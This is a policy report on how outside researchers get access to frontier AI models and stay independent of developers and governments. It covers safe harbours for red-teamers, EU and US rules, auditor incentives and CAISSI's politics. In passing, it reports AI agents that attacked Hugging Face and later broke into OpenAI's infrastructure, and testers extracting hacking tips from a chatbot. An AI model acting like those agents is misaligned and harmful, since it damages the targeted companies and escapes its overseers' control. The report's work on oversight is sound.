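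Governments have more leverage, in principle, when they buy AI systems, because they could make access for outside testers a condition of sale. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The framework also notes that the Pentagon already stations its own staff in weapons contractors' factories, while outside AI researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong. A company worth more than a trillion dollars might give up a $200 million contract to keep its training records private, so requiring access in every government purchase would probably achieve more than demanding it in a single deal.

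Governments gain even less leverage by attaching conditions to computing resources, because the leading developers own far larger data centres than any government could offer them. Companies have instead donated resources. OpenAI, for example, promised up to $1 million in model credits to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource for work on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. The credits helped academics with their bills, but OpenAI was not obliged to offer them.

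The remaining option is a legal requirement that developers give outside researchers access. Few such requirements exist, and most rules that mention outside evaluation let the developer choose the evaluator.

### Terms of service and the 2024 safe harbour proposal

Researchers who test a model as ordinary customers may break the developer's terms of service, because a safety test may involve bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the system, which the terms typically forbid. The developer also cannot easily tell a researcher who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents from a criminal who does the same.

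The usual penalty is a ban. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce frames from films, as he and the scientist Gary Marcus described in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). A ban can also make a study's results for that company's model less precise, especially if it comes early. For example, a team might plan to send 1,000 harmful requests to each of five models, but one company closes the team's account after 200. If that company's model complies with 10% of requests, the margin of error rises from about 1.9 percentage points to 4.2.

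Lawsuits are a rarer but more expensive threat. A developer could sue for breach of contract or under US laws against hacking and circumventing copyright protections. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had gathered data for research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case the next year, but the non-profit had already had to pay for its defence. A university's lawyers may refuse to approve even a government-funded project because of the risk of being sued alone.

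*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow a company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would promise not to sue them, which the paper calls a legal safe harbour, and not to suspend their accounts, which it calls a technical safe harbour. Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, the paper suggests that it let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter, which also called for independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications so that companies would not choose their own evaluators.

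Companies had adopted only parts of this by then. OpenAI's policy covered research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, but its limits were unclear. Anthropic and Meta promised not to pursue good-faith security researchers but kept sole discretion over who had acted in good faith. Researchers therefore can't depend on the promise after an embarrassing finding, when they need it most. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

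US law has changed less. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt this research from the ban on circumventing copyright protections, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has asked Congress to add a safe harbour for generative AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposal to give researchers access to social media data. The European Union has gone furthest, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

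### What the rules require

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evaluation | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; companies use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Tests before release, with exceptions; free access after release | Evaluators the developer accepts |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission can demand access to a model | The Commission or experts it appoints |
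| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers disclose whether and how they use it | Anyone the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers disclose whether and how they use it | Anyone the developer chooses |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent audits | Licensed verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Assessment as part of approval before release | Verification organisations |
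| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside companies |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | An auditor the developer hires |

One of the EU code's two commitments on outside evaluation requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that might pose systemic risks before releasing it, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The developer appoints the evaluators, so an academic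 has no right to test a particular model before release.

The second commitment, which covers models already on the market, is more useful to academics. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and the written reasoning of both, where these exist. It must also publish its criteria for judging applications. A university team can therefore apply and point to the criteria if the company turns it down, but the code sets no minimum number of evaluators and provides no appeal. The code also does not require fine-tuning access, which proved very useful for finding hidden abilities.

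This part of the code also contains a safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use what they find to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. These terms match many of the requests in the 2024 letter, but the company still picks the evaluators. The safe harbour does not cover researchers with ordinary paid accounts.

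OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not settle whether it is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an ordinary grant-giver, the Commission can therefore get the experts it pays access to a model even if the developer objects. But it chooses the experts and the questions, so Article 92 does not help academics pursue ideas the Commission does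 not share.

### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), the bill would have required developers to assess risks and adopt safeguards, "subject to third-party auditing", before releasing their models. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act but wanted policy to rest on better evidence.

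SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year, requires much less. A large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that uses no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give outside testers access or a safe harbour.

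Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation. Disclosure may put some pressure on companies, because a company that reports no outside testing looks bad beside a competitor that reports some. But disclosure produces little new evidence about the models if companies continue to choose who tests them.

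New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's text. Both laws require developers to be open about outside evaluation but don't require any. Illinois's compulsory audits don't fill this gap, because they check only whether a developer follows its own plan.

### The federal proposals

A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed much stronger duties. It would have kept an advanced AI system off the market until it met federal safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy would have run the tests, examining training data and model weights and arranging third-party evaluations. As written, the bill provided for deeper access than any outside evaluator of a closed model had reported by January 2026.

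The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and it would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The July text, published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers a developer's governance, how it monitors risks and how it reduces those it detects, which is broader than checking compliance with the developer's own plan. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because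 it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Licensing keeps unqualified or compromised assessors out of the market, but it does not prevent a developer from picking the most lenient licensed assessor. A university laboratory could act as an assessor if it obtained a licence, but the audit requirement would not help a professor get access for her own grant-funded research.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verification organisations, but as part of a licensing system in which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. This would give the assessors more leverage than an annual audit would, because a developer that was slow to give them access would delay its own release.

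The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, quotes the Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy as saying the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". The evaluators would come from outside the company, but they would work for the government, so their testing would not be external research. Academics could join them or see the test results only if the government decided to allow it.

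Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. That is more than twice the longest recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Some companies want to influence the rules on outside review. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Without that requirement, academics could take part more easily, but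 developers could also more easily hire undemanding evaluators.

### The White House deadline

The only one of these American measures with a date this month is voluntary. Six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House in September that had no deadlines. On 3 December they agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

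- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The first deadline is for hiring the auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. Four weeks is enough time to hire a firm, but hardly enough to negotiate access to weights or training records. Because six companies will be looking for auditors at once and there are few to choose from, several may well hire organisations they already work with.

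The commitment concerns auditors, so it does not directly help independent academics. It could help them indirectly if the companies published their auditors' findings and the terms on which the auditors worked, because researchers could then ask for the same access.

### Compelled or voluntary access?

Voluntary access has produced the deepest outside work so far. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic's systems goes well beyond what the EU code requires, and such an arrangement would be hard to write into a statute in useful detail. A willing company will explain its tools, answer questions and fix whatever breaks, while a company forced to give access can hand over exactly what the law lists and let researchers work out the rest.

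When access is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can refuse it. ARI (2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments on transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for mandatory, independent audits. Even a developer that cooperates now can stop after a change of management, a lawsuit or one embarrassing report. Researchers who know this may soften their conclusions to keep their access.

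The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement to pass a government test can be enforced only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly argues that the government must do the assessments first, since no independent private market exists yet, and could later hand the work to private assessors it has approved.

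The amount of work looks manageable. If five developers each released four major models a year, and one team spent 20 business days testing each model, the testing would take 400 team-days a year, or about two full-time teams. Testing biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks separately would take five or six teams. Hiring specialists and starting quickly enough is harder, since releases come at uneven intervals.

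For open-ended academic research, somebody has to choose among the applicants, because a law that entitled every researcher to every model would be unworkable. If each of the 60 teams in the Alignment Project asked five companies for access, the companies would receive 300 requests in total, some from people who could not keep dangerous material secure.

In a related field, the EU already has regulators decide which researchers get access. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers who want internal data from the largest online platforms apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves the project, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request if disclosure would seriously endanger security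 or trade secrets.

A similar scheme for AI models could tie access to a public grant. The funder would judge the science, a separate security review would check the team, and the developer would have to provide a specified minimum, such as 20 business days of access to a version without safeguards, and fine-tuning where the research question required it. The developer could object on security grounds, but not because it disliked the likely result. The scheme would be slower than a voluntary agreement and would rarely give researchers access to a model before its release. It would be most useful for studies that a developer has reasons to refuse. Voluntary agreements could still provide the deeper access that few laws could specify.

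## Can the research be independent of AI developers?

Some outside researchers have published findings that embarrassed a developer they relied on for access and computing. But few are independent in every respect. A researcher who takes no money from a company may still use its free credits, accept its limits on what to study and let it read the report before publication. Evidence from drug trials and pollution audits suggests that ties like these can change results, and that examiners report more honestly when the company they examine doesn't choose or pay them.

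### How a developer can influence work it does not run

A developer can influence outside research in at least six ways:

- Cash grants and contracts give researchers a reason to choose questions the company likes, because they will want the next grant too.
- Free model credits have a similar effect. They usually work only on the company's own models, so they also make it cheaper to study those models than to compare them with a rival's.
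- A company that chooses its evaluator can avoid one known for harsh reports.
- A company with a right to review a report before publication can remove details, ask for a softer tone or delay the release.
- Voluntary access can end at any time, so researchers may hold back criticism in order to be invited again.
- AI companies often pay far more than universities, which gives researchers who hope to work for one a reason not to offend it.

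The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had several of these but still produced a damaging report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its free credits. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, says the model they ran came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim passages in the public one.

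The investigators admitted that they felt some pressure because their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI had leverage over the report because it could redact the text and could decline to invite the investigators again. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy objected that, for these reasons, nobody could call the report independent "in any sense", which overstates the problem. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and supplied more than a thousand transcripts, and the report describes about 700 agents attacking another company. It also opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. Still, OpenAI's leverage makes it harder to judge what the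 investigators left out than what they put in.

METR's terms with AI developers have improved. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By 2025 it could publish them after the company reviewed them. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but that METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. METR had used the draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to its request for clearer risk thresholds.

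People also move between companies and the organisations that examine them. UK AISI's chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI. Former insiders know where to look for problems. Some leave because they want to publish more freely. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, left OpenAI for METR after OpenAI allegedly became reluctant to release negative findings about AI's economic effects, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Moves from evaluators to companies are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it without realising.

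### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack.

The three say the company's reasons were pretexts. Korbak reported being told, only verbally and without details, that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR". Balesni reported being told in an exit call that the company had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove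 that access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI says the three former employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo it shared, OpenAI wrote that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

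OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees don't know what their former colleagues did wrong, so their safest response is to tell evaluators less. Written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator, agreed before an investigation begins, would protect both the employees and the company.

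In their letter, the three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first on-site assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The worry about access has more support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but says that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. One of the four assignments lasts only six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an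 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of these sources shows that the dismissals caused the restrictions.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

For a publicly funded body, Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will rely unusually heavily on AI companies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and technical support. If these contributions are taken at face value, the two companies could supply two-thirds of the lab's resources, with the government's £100 million making up the rest.

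There is a good case for this partnership. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Scientists can test a vaccine the same way no matter who paid for the computing, so the companies have little opportunity to distort the result. The lab also needs access that money alone may not buy, because developers limit who can use their models' most sensitive biological abilities. It has two rival suppliers, so it would still have one if the other withdrew.

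The conflict would be much more serious if the lab began to assess its sponsors' models. The lab's mission includes helping Britain understand biological threats, and the government says the lab will research risks "enabled by advances in AI". If ministers asked whether a new OpenAI model made it easier for a novice to recreate a virus, the lab would need OpenAI's permission to test a version without safeguards. An alarming answer could delay a product from OpenAI, which supplies about a third of the lab's resources.

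Credits can also influence the lab's work without anyone at a company intending it. If scientists build their tools around the models they can use for free, they may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. They also have less reason to test open-weight models, which an attacker might prefer. Nvidia's recent pledge of $250 million in computing for British AI safety research is also not cash, but it may restrict researchers' choice of models less, because they can run any open-weight model on general-purpose computing.

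The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The government announced it without publishing rules on conflicts of interest, publication or what happens if a company withdraws. It also named no director, site or start date and did not say what period the £100 million covers, as Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government can therefore still set the terms. The simplest safeguard would be to leave any assessment of the sponsors' models to UK AISI or another team that uses none of the companies' credits.

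Working closely with companies helps get problems fixed. UK AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They share such findings with developers, who try to fix the flaws and report back. A company might take longer to fix the same flaw if it were found by a critic it distrusted.

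Company money in the Alignment Project is less worrying. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the project's £27 million but did not choose which research to fund, and most of the funded research is meant to find new methods, not to evaluate a sponsor's product. When the result is a mathematical proof, other scientists can check it without OpenAI's permission.

### Does company money change the findings?

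The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (plausible range 1.19 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). They were an estimated 1.37 times as likely to report favourable findings on harms, but the range of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show a difference.

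The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of research quality, and they did better at keeping participants and staff unaware of who got which treatment. Any bias therefore probably came from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or not publishing disappointing results. Companies may also test products that they have good reason to think will work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias.

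Researchers who test AI models make similar choices about which version to test, how hard to try to draw out its abilities and what to compare it with. A badly run drug trial often hurts the sponsor because it fails to detect a benefit, but a badly run test for dangerous abilities tends to find none, which helps the developer. Sponsors of AI tests may therefore have less reason than drug companies to insist on careful work, although a developer that wants to advertise its model's abilities has the opposite incentive.

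A reassuring result can be correct even if companies helped fund the research. The developers' industry body helped fund the laboratory uplift trial, while UK AISI paid for RAND's cyberattack trial, and the two trials reached similarly inconclusive results. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because trials that small could easily both have missed a moderate effect.

Evidence from AI research is weaker. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at tenure-track AI researchers at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be established had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but not whether they changed anyone's conclusions.

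*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about selection. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level by chance. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but the statistical problem doesn't depend on their motives. A developer can get the same advantage by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the best one.

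### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their examiners. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

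1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

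How evaluators are selected and paid probably affects their honesty in AI too. The size of the effect may differ, because few AI evaluators have been accused of inventing results, and their worst incentives may lead them to test too little instead. The researchers also made the changes together, so the effect of random assignment without the repeated measurements is unknown.

Repeating measurements could be cheaper for AI than for chimney smoke, because a second team could run the same questions on the same version of a model without visiting a site. But developers would have to preserve that version and let the second team use it. The two teams would also need to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability, which is much harder to define than the concentration of particles in smoke.

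### Disclosure, publication rights and pooled funds

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but also the weakest. It lets readers treat a result with more caution but doesn't change the researcher's incentives. It can even make matters worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

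Late disclosure does little to help people who have already relied on the work. The research group Epoch AI built a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with OpenAI's money, and OpenAI had access to most of the questions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding publicly until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with them. A useful disclosure would cover credits, access and the right to review drafts as well as cash, and contributors should get it before they agree to take part.

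Publication rights are more valuable if researchers and companies agree on them before anyone knows the results. The agreement should list what the company may remove, such as passwords or instructions for making a weapon, and set a deadline for its review. It should let researchers say when they have removed something important, as METR did, and name someone other than the company to settle disputes. Researchers can also register their questions and planned analysis in advance, so that others notice if the results never appear.

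These terms have to allow for genuine hazards. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, said that a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats was awaiting an "information hazard review" before publication. Such a review is sensible for this material, but without a deadline and a named decision-maker, outsiders can't tell a careful delay from an attempt to suppress a finding.

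With a pooled fund, companies don't pay researchers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes one with published criteria for assessors and approved methods of evaluation. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute ran at first. The plan also calls for checks such as the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision.

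Pooling protects individual projects better than it protects the fund as a whole. If OpenAI had withdrawn its £5.6 million from the Alignment Project before the awards, the fund could have paid for about 12 fewer projects of average size. The fund's managers might avoid offending such a large donor even if grant-holders didn't know which company's money they had received. Multi-year commitments would reduce that pressure.

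Random assignment prevents developers from choosing their own evaluators. Suppose ten teams are qualified to test a model, and their chances of finding a certain flaw range from 50% to 95% in equal steps. A developer that picks the weakest team faces a 50% chance of discovery. If someone else draws the team by lot, the chance is 72.5% on average. Teams would also stop gaining business by being lenient, so the weakest might improve. The method works less well in specialised fields with only two or three competent teams, and teams have to pass a security check before the draw.

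### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies in a proposal for auditing AI companies. It responds to an old worry. In NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), members of the public had already warned that auditors can become captive to the companies that hire them. The proposal works like this:

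1. Congress creates a clearinghouse that oversees AI auditing firms and is itself subject to direct government oversight.
2. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits the firms that meet them.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the system and help new auditors to enter the market.
4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse acts as a neutral intermediary and assigns an accredited auditor.

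This would remove the two incentives that most compromised the Gujarat auditors, because the developer would neither choose the auditor nor negotiate its fee. In that respect it is stronger than the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, in which licensed organisations compete in a market and AI companies opt in. Competition can lower costs and encourage better methods, but it also rewards leniency.

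The clearinghouse's main weakness is that developers can opt out. Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so a factory that disliked its auditor could not leave the system. If five developers paid equal fees and one left after a harsh report, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income.

Congress could encourage companies to join by giving audited companies some protection from lawsuits. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer that passed a weak audit might then be harder to sue than one that was never audited. Congress would not need to offer this protection if membership were compulsory.

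The fees would also have to cover computing, or auditors would still depend on free credits. The six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of credits. At that rate, 25 investigations would use up CAISSI's entire $10 million annual budget, not counting the investigators' pay. Paying for credits would still send money to the company under investigation, but the company could no longer limit an inquiry by refusing to provide free credits.

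The proposal is for audits, so it would not fund academics pursuing their own questions. A grant programme could still adopt the proposal's last step without waiting for Congress. For example, if a developer offered UK AISI three places for outside researchers, UK AISI could choose the teams by lot from all grant-holders with a suitable project who had passed a security check.

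## Can the research be independent of the government that pays?

Outside researchers are better protected from political pressure than the staff of a government testing centre, but in the United States both have lost protection since 2025. Officials can steer which questions get money, choose who receives it, or restrict what researchers publish. A suppressed report may still come out through a leak or a lawsuit, but when officials steer money away from a question, no report exists to be released, so this kind of pressure is much harder to detect.

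### Political control of CAISSI

CAISSI's staff are federal employees, so their work is not external research, but the centre has recently experienced all three kinds of pressure.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) said he was acting "under the direction of President Trump". The centre took its present name in 2026, when the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

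According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure US dominance of international standards. These last two duties give it a reason to avoid findings that European regulators could use against an American company. There is no public evidence that it has changed a result for this reason.

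In May 2026 NIST also changed the centre's network of outside organisations, dropping "safety" from the name of its AI consortium and saying the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported. The consortium still works on measurement, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists testing and evaluation among the consortium's tasks.

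Britain also changed the priorities of UK AISI in February 2025, when ministers renamed the institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and a narrower focus on security may leave more money for research on dual-use models. Setting them becomes a problem when officials avoid a question because they expect an unwelcome answer.

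The pressure on people is easier to see. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the US centre, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in dispute with. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported at the time that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting director, and he has run the centre since then.

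In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out that month's executive order, though the centre would continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Within weeks, Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's public work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

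The halt was partial. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (NIST, 2026). The same month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. It also continues to publish guidance. According to NIST, a draft on how to run uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The draft could help outside researchers design better experiments, but it contains no information about what the latest American models can do. If a government publishes assessments only of its rivals' models, the public gets a distorted picture even when every report is accurate.

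The administration also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework after settling a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

In November 2026, ABC News reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials and doesn't name the office. It is unclear whether the office is the AI task force that Trump had formed a month earlier, as described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

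Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the President could bring the centre, which has a $10 million budget, more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre's earlier lack of influence supports the second view. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested one of them only days before, and its results had little effect on the decision, while senior officials and business leaders with access to the President had much more. Transformer also notes that UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute appears to have more influence across government than the centre does.

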